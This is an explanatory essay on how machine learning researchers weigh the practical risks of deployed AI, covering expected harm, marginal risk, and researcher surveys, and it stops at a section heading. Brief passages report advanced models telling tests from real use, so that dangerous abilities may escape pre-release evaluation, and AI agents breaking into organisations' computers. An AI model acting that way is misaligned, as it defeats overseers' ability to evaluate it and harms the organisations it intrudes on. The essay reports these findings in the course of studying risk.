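# How machine learning researchers judge the practical risks of systems in use

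## What researchers judge when they judge the risk of a system in use

Machine learning programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Hospitals, banks, car companies and much of the public use them every day. Some of the researchers who build and study these programs think people exaggerate the danger, while others think people underrate it. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the word "risk" for different quantities.

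Researchers judge a deployed system, meaning a trained model in real use together with the software, people and rules around it. These surroundings matter because the same model can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, describes a typical gap in which the company that trains a model sees one set of dangers, and the organisation that uses it for a particular purpose may not recognise that this use brings others.

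### Three kinds of system

A scoring model turns facts about a person into a number. Hospitals use such models to estimate the chance that a patient will get worse, lenders the chance that an applicant will not repay, and some courts the chance that an offender will reoffend. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) works through the court example. The model does one job for a fairly well-understood group of people, and usually a person decides what to do with the number. A wrong score can leave a patient untreated or lead a lender to refuse an applicant, and often nobody finds out why.

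A driverless car acts on its own within fractions of a second, and its crashes are easy to notice. Its makers can reduce the danger by limiting where it drives. Engineers call the conditions in which a system should behave properly its operational design domain. For a car, these conditions include certain roads, weather and speeds.

A general-purpose chatbot has no such boundary. People use the same product to draft a letter, ask about a rash and repair a program. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the risk of such models is intractable to evaluate because they have too many applications, each with its own dangers. Agents add a further problem because they take actions on their own, such as running code or using websites. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment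 by more than 100 experts, that this gives people less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

### From hazard to expected harm

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Risk also takes into account how probable the harm is and how bad it would be, so naming a hazard does not establish the size of the risk. In an informal example from Khlaaf, the hazard is a language model whose output is biased in ways that hurt some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates the severity as "critical", because the bias could contribute to injuries to several people or to consequential errors affecting many. She rates the likelihood as "occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten.

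Safety engineers have used this pair of quantities for decades, and the European Union's AI Act defines risk the same way. Some standards bodies use a wider definition. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) contrasts the Act with the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in which risk also covers good effects. A researcher who lists only harms under "risk" may therefore be following the narrower definition, though a reader who expects the wider one will think the good effects have been left out.

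Comparing the severity of a death, a lost job and a leaked medical record requires a common scale, and every such scale is open to argument. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to rate 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-step scale. The top step, "catastrophic", covered more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Taken literally, this equates one death with $100,000 in losses, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the anchors at each step may not be equivalent.

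Expected harm combines the two quantities. For each possible bad outcome, multiply its probability (p) by its severity (s), then add up the results:

expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

A hypothetical delivery robot has a 10% chance each year of breaking one person's ankle and a 1% chance of causing a pile-up that injures 20 people. If every injury counts equally, its expected harm is 0.1 × 1 + 0.01 × 20, or 0.3 injuries a year. The pile-up accounts for two thirds of that, so anyone who looked only at what usually goes wrong with the robot would miss most of the risk.

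The calculation also needs exposure, the amount of use: miles driven, questions answered, patients scored. Ten crashes in ten thousand miles and ten crashes in ten million miles are very different records. (Some writers, *Foundations for Risk Assessment* among them, use "exposure" for the people or things that a hazard might reach, which is a separate matter.)

In practice, each probability is a product of several steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks from four numbers: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. A model's skill at hacking is only part of such a calculation. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, complain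 that most published estimates include a measurement of what the model can do but no estimate of how much harm follows.

### Accidents, misuse and diffuse effects

Researchers commonly sort harms by how they come about. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) uses the headings accident, misuse and structural risk, a division that Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe set out in a 2019 essay. Bengio and colleagues similarly divide risks into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks. They use "systemic risks" to mean the effects of wide adoption on work, institutions and people's ability to make their own choices, and warn that the AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

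Some harms do not fit neatly under these headings. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. Khlaaf objects to any account of safety that stops there, because a system can do exactly what its designers wanted and still hurt someone. For example, a driverless car told to get into the correct lane before a turn can obey by cutting in front of a cyclist. Keeping the cyclist safe takes a separate requirement, such as that the car must not cross a lane line if this would force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve harder than a set limit. Similarly, a hiring model can work as intended and still do harm by reproducing the prejudice in an employer's past decisions.

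The meaning of "misuse" is also unclear. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, separates "malicious use", where someone intends harm, from "misuse", where someone uses AI incorrectly or inappropriately. A fraudster who has a chatbot write scam emails is engaged in malicious use, while a clinic that scores children with a model built for adults is engaged in misuse. Yet the reply quoted as typical of misuse is about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds much like malicious use.

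Job loss fits the formula worst. It doesn't happen at a single moment and seldom has a single cause. When an employer hires fewer junior writers, for example, there is no incident to record. Murray and colleagues say they do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks such as labour disruption. Two researchers can therefore disagree about "the risk of AI" while accepting the same figures, because one is thinking mainly of crashes and the other mainly of wages.

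### Marginal risk

Researchers use the term marginal risk for the harm from a system that would not have happened without it. This can be much smaller than the total harm from the system.

Suppose hospitals use a diagnostic model 2 million times a year. It errs in 0.1% of cases, or 2,000 times, and 5% of those errors injure someone, which makes 100 injuries. Suppose also that clinicians working alone would have injured 150 people in the same cases. The model's errors then injure 100 people a year, but there are 50 fewer injuries than there would be without it. A campaigner could truthfully quote the first figure and a manufacturer the second.

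The balance also doesn't show which people are injured. The 100 people whom the model injures need not be among the 150 whom the clinicians would have injured. If the two groups don't overlap, the switch spares 150 people and injures 100 others who would have been fine. Those 100 have a grievance, even though the net result is still 50 fewer injuries.

A model's marginal risk depends on the alternative it is compared with. If the realistic alternative in the invented case were clinicians who consult the model and then decide for themselves, and this arrangement injured only 60 people a year, letting the model decide alone would add 40 injuries a year. Its marginal risk would change from minus 50 to plus 40, even though the model is the same.

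The idea became prominent in the debate over open models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much such models add to existing dangers. Their method is to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily new defences could meet it, and state the assumptions. They use it to explain why researchers reach opposite conclusions about biological weapons. One researcher shows that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another replies that the same information is already on the internet, but nobody has specified what the model should be compared with. Six of the seven published misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues checked left some part of the analysis incomplete.

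The method can find high added risk as well as low. Kapoor and colleagues found little added risk from open models that search software for security holes, because attackers and defenders already had automated tools for this. They found considerable added risk for fake sexual images of real people, because the models made these much easier for unskilled people to produce. Estimates of marginal risk depend on the date as well as the baseline. The security finding dates from early 2024. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues were reporting that criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively used general-purpose AI in their operations, but left open whether attack or defence would gain more.

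Researchers have not agreed on a baseline for judging risk. NIST notes that a system meant to replace human work needs a human baseline, which is hard to construct because machines do the work differently. Developers of the most capable models use different baselines, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Some compare a new model with what is already on the market. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft's safety framework for this, because it makes the company's judgment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. If every firm did the same, each release could seem to add little danger while the total kept growing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools.

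### What "overstated" can mean

Go back to the invented diagnostic model, with its 100 injuries a year, and imagine a newspaper article about it that a researcher calls overstated. The researcher could mean any of these:

- The article puts the probability too high. It reports 1,000 injuries a year.
- The article puts the severity too high. It describes the injuries as life-threatening when most of them amount to a second biopsy.
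- The article is about the wrong risk. Its figures are correct, but the same hospital has an appointment chatbot that turns away urgent cases, and no reporter has looked at it.
- The article leaves out the benefits. It gives the 100 injuries and never mentions the 150.

Each complaint calls for different evidence. Better counts of injuries would settle whether a risk's probability has been overstated, but not whether the risk gets too much attention, because that depends on what else deserves attention. Calling a risk "understated" can likewise be a claim about its probability or about the attention it gets.

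A person can call one risk overstated and another understated without contradiction, because each risk adds separately to the total expected harm. One respondent to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey was worried not about a superintelligent machine going rogue but about "how people deploy way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit". Neither "optimist" nor "pessimist" describes that view of AI. A person can also make both judgments about the same system. A researcher may think that chatbots give dangerous medical advice less often than headlines suggest, but that the advice does more damage than they suggest because the person reading it is alone. Whether the expected harm is then higher or lower than the headlines imply depends on the sizes of the two corrections. Some people see exaggeration itself as the danger, and survey respondents named hype as one of their worries.

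Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after them. A researcher who tests a model alone and one who studies the finished product, with its filters and human reviewers, will report different risks, and each may suspect the other of bias.

### Criteria besides probability and severity

A system that is certain to injure 100 people every year has the same expected harm as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of injuring a million. Hardly anyone regards the two as equivalent, which suggests that people care about things that expected harm leaves out. EU legislators included several of these in the AI Act's *Article 7*, which lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a new use of AI to the Act's high-risk category.

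Researchers also consider whether a harm can be reversed. A lender can reconsider a refused loan, but an operation on the wrong organ is permanent. Under the AI Act, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Releasing a system can also be irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies, which is a large part of why open models attract more concern than closed ones of similar ability.

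Researchers also ask who bears the harm. NIST observes that the people a system harms are often not its users. A rejected applicant, for example, did not choose the scoring model. Under the AI Act, it matters whether people can opt out, how much power the operator has over them, and whether the harm falls disproportionately on one group. Saeri and colleagues describe a form of moral hazard: their specialists judged users and the public most vulnerable, and developers and governments most responsible for acting. An average does not show these differences. If the 100 injuries in the invented hospital all fell on patients with dark skin, the total would be the same, but most people would judge the risk differently.

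Researchers also consider whether anyone would notice a failure, since an error that people catch in a minute does less damage than one that runs for years. Touzet and colleagues propose adapting to AI an engineering method called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, which scores each possible failure for severity, frequency and ease of detection. Khlaaf thinks such methods are unsuitable because engineers developed them for parts that wear out at random and at known rates, while software fails because of its design. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for advanced models to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might not show up before release.

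The last criterion is how much evidence to demand before acting. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. NIST cautions that failing to measure a risk does not show whether it is high or low. The AI Act sets a fairly low bar, since documented allegations of harm can count in favour of stricter rules. In aviation, the burden is on the builder. US regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and Murray and colleagues cite this figure as the kind of explicit limit that estimates of AI risk would make possible. The present evidence on chatbots will therefore alarm a researcher who wants the aviation standard but seem thin to one who wants proof of injury before any restriction.

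## What surveys of researchers have found

A few company leaders and prominent scientists do most of the public talking about AI, so the best evidence of what other researchers think comes from surveys. Two are large enough to examine closely. University College London (UCL) ran one in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the other in the autumn of 2023 and received 2,778. Both asked mostly about AI in general or AI decades from now, so they give only indirect evidence of how researchers judge systems already in use.

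### The UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues, the UCL team, had no ready-made list of AI researchers, so they built one from 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, an online archive for papers that often have not yet been peer reviewed. The papers came from its sections on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and had 165,226 different authors. The team invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, sent two reminders, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They offered no payment.

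They give a response rate of 7.6%, which is close to the 8% that Luye Bao and colleagues got in a similar survey of AI scientists. But the 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and many of those people are missing from the results:

- 7,595 people started, or 7.6% of those invited.
- 5,318 people finished, or 5.3%.
- 4,260 people are in the analysis, or 4.3%. The team kept only finished surveys whose respondents had also ticked a consent box.

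The published percentages describe about one in 23 of the researchers the team contacted. Of this group, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, 71% had a PhD and 81% were men. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. The survey was available only in English, which may have lowered the Chinese share. Three quarters said their job mostly involves AI, but this includes both people who study particular systems in use and theorists, who may know little about how a hospital or a bank uses a model.

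On the broadest question, 87% said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said the risks are greater. When the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the British public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%.

The 87% is good evidence that few researchers think AI is bad on balance, but poor evidence that they think people exaggerate the risks. The group would include both a researcher who thinks AI does enormous harm and equally enormous good and one who thinks it does hardly any harm. Someone in the group could also believe that the press underrates the harm, as long as they rate the benefits higher.

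O'Donovan and colleagues then offered a list of possible harms. Researchers most often picked disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime, which were also the top three for the British public. A list limits what people can say, though, so the team also asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They got 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of these into categories, the team revised the categories together, and they ended up with 51. This is a selection:

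| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | People who use AI to do harm on purpose |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | Replacement of human workers |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts who misunderstand AI |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims and promises |
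| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair results for some groups |
| Performance | 4.0% | Confident errors and other failures |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | AI that does not follow human values or instructions |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Nothing | 1.4% | No worry at all |

Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the shares overlap and add up to about 137% across the full list. No single worry dominates, and even the largest category, malicious use, accounts for only about 390 people. Nearly a quarter of the answers mention at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, so a large group worries mainly about what people do with AI once they have it. Two thirds of researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects in the world, so worrying about how AI is used doesn't necessarily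 mean blaming the users.

The most noticed figure is the 3.4% for existential risk, about 126 people, but it depends heavily on how the coders defined their categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the work, grants that subjective judgment shaped the categories and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. The coders also had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these and the alignment and control category to existential risk gives at most 12%. That total is too high, because it counts some answers twice and includes some alignment worries about decisions that people already hand to machines. A reasonable range for the share of researchers whose main fear is advanced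 AI getting out of control is 3% to perhaps 10%, still a small minority.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and worry about how people use it. The worries fit this reading, but the answers about artificial general intelligence (AGI) fit it less well, since 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The team did not define AGI, so some of those who agreed may have had something modest in mind. Even someone who expects machines to match human abilities one day can be more worried about fraud in the meantime.

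Researchers' expectations about the future seem to affect what they worry about now. Those who think AGI is inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who don't) and less likely to name hype (2% compared with 10%). They were also more likely to name privacy (5% compared with 2%), which is harder to explain because privacy is a problem with or without AGI.

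### Does the public worry too much?

The UCL survey comes closest to addressing the dispute over exaggeration. It asked researchers whether they agreed with a statement that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Researchers who worked in firms agreed more often than others did.

People in firms may be biased because their salaries and reputations depend on AI, but they may also be better informed because they see more of how finished products behave. It's also possible that people who already find the public's fears excessive are more willing to take a job at an AI company. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The statement also doesn't specify which risks it means, so a respondent who thinks that people overrate some and underrate others could honestly choose either answer.

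On related questions, similar shares in each sector agreed that most people do not understand the potential risks of AI and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Firm-based researchers were somewhat more likely than others to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. Almost none of them named the environment, compared with 2% in universities and research organisations. Firm-based researchers therefore worry about somewhat different things, rather than simply being calmer, and more of them think that the public is mistaken.

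*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the team's first report on the survey, adds that researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, a term from the sociology of science for the belief that people distrust a technology because they don't know enough about it. The same researchers thought it more important for society to debate the risks of AI than the benefits. Many of them apparently want the public to discuss the risks but doubt that it knows enough to do so well.

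### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about the future of AI since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), a journal article published in October 2025, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The answers are now mainly of historical interest, since respondents gave even the latest ones less than a year after ChatGPT launched. They still matter because people continue to cite them and because the team asked about risk in several different ways.

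For the 2023 round, the team contacted researchers who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They offered payment for taking part, and 15% of those contacted did. To keep the survey short, they put many questions only to random subsets of respondents.

The best-known result comes from a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%. The mean was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave much larger numbers. More than a third gave at least 10%.

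The median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by another team, which found a median of 2% among 524 authors at two of the same conferences. The stable 5% may therefore partly reflect how AI Impacts runs its surveys, or people's preference for round numbers.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. The same pattern makes UCL's 87% hard to interpret, because a person can expect things to go well and still think there is a serious chance of disaster.

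A separate block of questions is closer to practical risk. The team showed 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. These are the shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the five highest-rated scenarios:

- AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes: 86%
- AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale: 79%
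- AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73%
- Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations: 73%
- AI worsens economic inequality: 71%

Near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless got 47%, and no scenario got less than 30%. The scenarios at the top of the list are mostly things that people do with AI, some of which they were already doing in 2023. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't show whether respondents thought a scenario especially likely or especially disastrous.

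The team also asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 55% answered "almost entirely" (11%) or "to a large extent" (44%), while 17% answered "not much" or "hardly at all". The 2022 figures were almost the same, at 59% and 17%. This question and UCL's statement about public worry are the closest either team came to asking whether people overstate the risks, and a majority leaned towards yes.

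People who misunderstand a technology can also underestimate its risks. Someone who thinks that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, for example, will probably worry too little about its errors. In answer to another question, 70% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. If the 55% and the 70% both hold for the whole sample, at least a quarter of respondents (55 + 70 − 100) must think both that much of the concern rests on misunderstanding and that the risks deserve more work than they get.

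Respondents split almost evenly on how fast AI should develop. When asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. Only 5% chose "much slower", while 16% chose "much faster".

### Why 3% and 5% do not conflict

UCL's 3% is a share of people and AI Impacts' 5% is a probability, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

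Researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction is a poor guide to the share who name extinction as their top worry, and the reverse is also true. If 100 researchers all put the chance at 5% but worry most about fraud, the median is 5% and none of them name extinction. If three of the 100 are instead certain that AI will kill everyone and the other 97 are certain that it won't, the median is zero and 3% name extinction.

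Researchers' answers about misinformation depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the UCL survey less than a year later, 8.8% named it as their top worry. The gap comes from the question format, not from a drop in concern. AI Impacts had respondents rate each risk on a list, while UCL asked them to name one without a list. Someone who quotes only one of these figures can therefore make researchers seem either relaxed or alarmed about the same risk.

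At least half of the AI Impacts respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 5% or more, yet only 3% of respondents in the UCL survey named extinction as their top worry. These results are still odd together. A 5% chance that 8 billion people die is an expected 400 million deaths, so someone who believed that number and ranked worries by expected harm would put extinction far ahead of misinformation or lost jobs.

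Some of the gap is easy to explain. The two teams surveyed different people, and the 5% depends on the assumption that machines will one day outdo humans at everything, which respondents may consider remote. Many people also don't rank their worries by multiplying probability by severity, and may care more about harm they can picture or do something about. But plenty of respondents probably wouldn't stick to their 5% if they had to act on it, since entering a small round number is an easy way to say they can't rule the outcome out.

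### The dispute over the questions

Critics of AI Impacts object mainly to the questions it asks. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take its 2023 survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He thinks asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity.

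O'Donovan and colleagues reject the whole approach of asking researchers for forecasts. They argue that AI Impacts treats its respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future. Respondents must give a probability, so they can't say that the question is badly posed, that they don't know, or that another danger matters more. O'Donovan and colleagues also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

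Katja Grace, the first author, and her colleagues concede that researchers' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", and that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They defend the survey on the grounds that AI researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, which puts them among the people best placed to make an educated guess, and that the average of many poor guesses is sometimes fairly accurate. To address framing effects, they worded the same question differently for randomly assigned groups and published the differences in the answers.

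The way a question was asked made a large difference to the forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outdoing humans at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability that this would happen by certain years, and their answers implied 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date at which the chance reaches 50% moved from 2047 to 2116, even though the two events are nearly the same. They accept that such effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of the forecasts.

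The answers about extinction varied less. The team used three similar wordings, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. When the team asked about AI advances causing extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. When it asked about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI, 51% did, even though the narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two questions and the gap is small enough to be chance, but if respondents had thought carefully, the more specific wording should have produced a clearly lower figure.

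Grace and colleagues mention a more drastic example from Ezra Karger's research on existential risk, in which college graduates' estimates of the danger from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other rare events. Grace and colleagues think that their own respondents, who are used to numbers, are probably less suggestible. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. That could mean that reflection raises the estimate, or that people who already find the danger plausible spend more time thinking about it.

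Dietterich's complaint is stronger against the headline number than against the other results. A question about extinction can plant the idea of extinction, so nobody should treat the resulting 5% as a measurement of the danger. But this effect can't easily explain why respondents rated misinformation above every other scenario, including a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals. If the survey had pushed respondents towards doom, they would probably have rated that catastrophe higher.

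UCL's open question is fairer in one respect, since it doesn't suggest any particular worry. But because it asks for only "one thing", it doesn't record lesser concerns, even when a researcher worries about extinction nearly as much as about fraud. The UCL team also sorted the answers themselves and had a view of their own, describing the 3% as "offering a corrective" to AI safety researchers' focus on speculative dangers. This is a reason for caution, of the same sort that they raise about AI Impacts, but not a reason to reject the result.

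### How non-response could move a result

Both teams heard from only a small part of the people they wrote to. The true share of all invited researchers who hold some opinion is

true share = r × a + (1 − r) × b

where r is the fraction who answered, a is the share with that opinion among those who answered, and b is the share among those who didn't. In the UCL survey r is 0.043. For the opinion that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, a is 9%, so those who answered contribute 0.043 × 9%, or about 0.4 percentage points. Everything else depends on b, which nobody knows. If 4% of the silent researchers hold the opinion, the true share is 4.2%. If 20% of them do, it's 19.5%.

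A large sample doesn't correct for any differences between the people who answered and those who didn't. With 4,260 responses, chance would rarely move a figure of 9% by as much as one percentage point, but that calculation assumes the two groups are alike, which is in doubt.

A modest difference in willingness to answer is enough to mislead. Suppose a team invites 100,000 researchers, and consider two invented cases:

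| | Worried researchers answer less | Worried researchers answer more |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who really think the risks are greater | 20,000 (20%) | 5,000 (5%) |
| How many of them answer | 2%, or 400 | 8%, or 400 |
| How many of the others answer | 5% of 80,000, or 4,000 | 4.2% of 95,000, or 3,990 |
| Share in the published result | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Both cases produce about the 9% that UCL published, from about as many responses, yet the true share is four times as large in one as in the other. Either case could plausibly arise, since researchers who are uneasy about AI may be glad that someone asked, or those who like their field may be happier to spend time on a survey about it.

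Dietterich was on the list for the AI Impacts survey, but he disliked its premise and his opinion is not in the results. If many researchers reacted as he did, the survey's figure for extinction is too high. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying respondents and revealing little about the content in advance. Of those who began the survey, 95% finished. The team also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This suggests little bias by career stage or region, for example, but sceptical and worried researchers could still have responded at different rates within each group. Better evidence against such a bias is that only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so the sample evidently wasn't dominated by people who treat the subject as a cause.

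The UCL team took fewer precautions. They did not pay participants, and they say some self-selection is likely. The make-up of the sample can also affect the results. Bias was the main worry for 8% of women and 4% of men. Men made up 81% of the sample, and the overall figure was 4.5%. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 6%, which would put bias ahead of hype.

Some results could hold even if non-respondents' views differed considerably from respondents'. UCL's 87% would fall below half of everyone invited only if no more than 48% of non-respondents held that view, 39 points lower than among respondents. AI Impacts' 86% on misinformation would fall below half only if the share among non-respondents were below 44%. Gaps that size are possible but would be surprising. The median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes is much less robust. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents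 gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance. If only 48% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%.

Most AI researchers in 2023 and 2024 likely thought AI was worthwhile on balance and took misinformation seriously. These surveys can't show whether 5% or 15% of them thought the risks outweighed the benefits, and the smaller worries in the UCL list could easily rank differently among the people who didn't reply.

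### Opinion since 2024

Both surveys are now old for a field that changes this quickly, and opinion appears to have moved since, at least inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the automation of AI research. They wrote of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will grow faster than people can understand or control. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

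The statement can still be consistent with the UCL result that researchers in firms were the most inclined to think that the public worries too much, because the two groups differ. The firms in the UCL survey include any company whose staff post papers, while the signatories work for the few that build the most advanced models. The statement is also about what could happen once AI does AI research, so a signatory might well think that the public worries too much about today's chatbots.

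A petition also can't show how common a view is. Only people who agree with a statement sign it, and nobody recorded how many employees saw this one and chose not to, so we can't calculate what share the 1,171 signers represent. The petition is good evidence that some of the people building AI are seriously concerned about its pace. Finding out whether researchers as a whole have become more worried since 2024 would require asking the UCL questions again, with a new sample drawn in the same way.

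## The view that the risks are overstated

Some of the best-known people in machine learning think that alarm about AI goes far beyond what the evidence supports. The most outspoken is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded AMI Labs. Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the online teaching company Coursera, and Michael I. Jordan, a professor emeritus at Berkeley, hold similar views. Jordan told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term.

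Researchers who think the risks are overstated object mostly to warnings that AI will escape human control or kill everyone. This doesn't mean they think AI is harmless. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) calls AI-enabled warfare alarming and job losses tragic, and wants limits on applications that hurt people. The dispute over loss of control and extinction now bears directly on practical risk, because AI agents broke into real organisations' computers in 2026 and the two sides interpret those incidents in opposite ways.

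### The 2023 argument about attention

Part of the case for this view dates from 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University told VentureBeat that such talk was "sucking the air out of the room". He had read the transcript of a US Senate hearing on AI and found no proposal for dealing with AI's existing harms or benefits. He also disliked the media's reverence for "hero scientists" such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. He agreed with Sara Hooker, of the research lab Cohere for AI, that the people preoccupied with extinction were a loud fringe group.

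Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the argument at length in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* the same year. They granted that AI could conceivably cause extinction. But they argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems, so ranking extinction high pushes down other risks, such as biased decisions or surveillance. They said the world spends little on deflecting meteors for the same reason. "Overstated" can mean several things, and here the complaint is that a possible future harm gets attention that should go to present ones.

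Richards and colleagues also object to multiplying a tiny probability by an infinite harm, since the answer is infinite however small the probability. That is correct, but the eight billion deaths in an extinction are a finite harm. Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century, according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. At that probability the expected harm is 800 deaths in a hundred years, and many harms from systems in use are larger. The 5% from the AI Impacts survey, read as a chance of extinction, gave 400 million deaths, or 500,000 times as many. Cho commented that choosing any such number always involves subjectivity, which applies to Ng's estimate too.

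Whether attention to one risk comes at the expense of another is a factual question. Constantin points out that a single explanatory paragraph of the EU's AI Act names disinformation, accidents in critical sectors and loss of control. European lawmakers evidently considered both kinds of risk, although naming a risk takes much less effort than enforcing a rule about it.

The essay and the remarks by Cho and Hooker all predate the agents of 2026, so they don't show where any of these people stand in the current dispute. Ng has hardly changed his wording since 2023. People also still make the attention argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI is already doing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse.

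### Faults that engineers can fix

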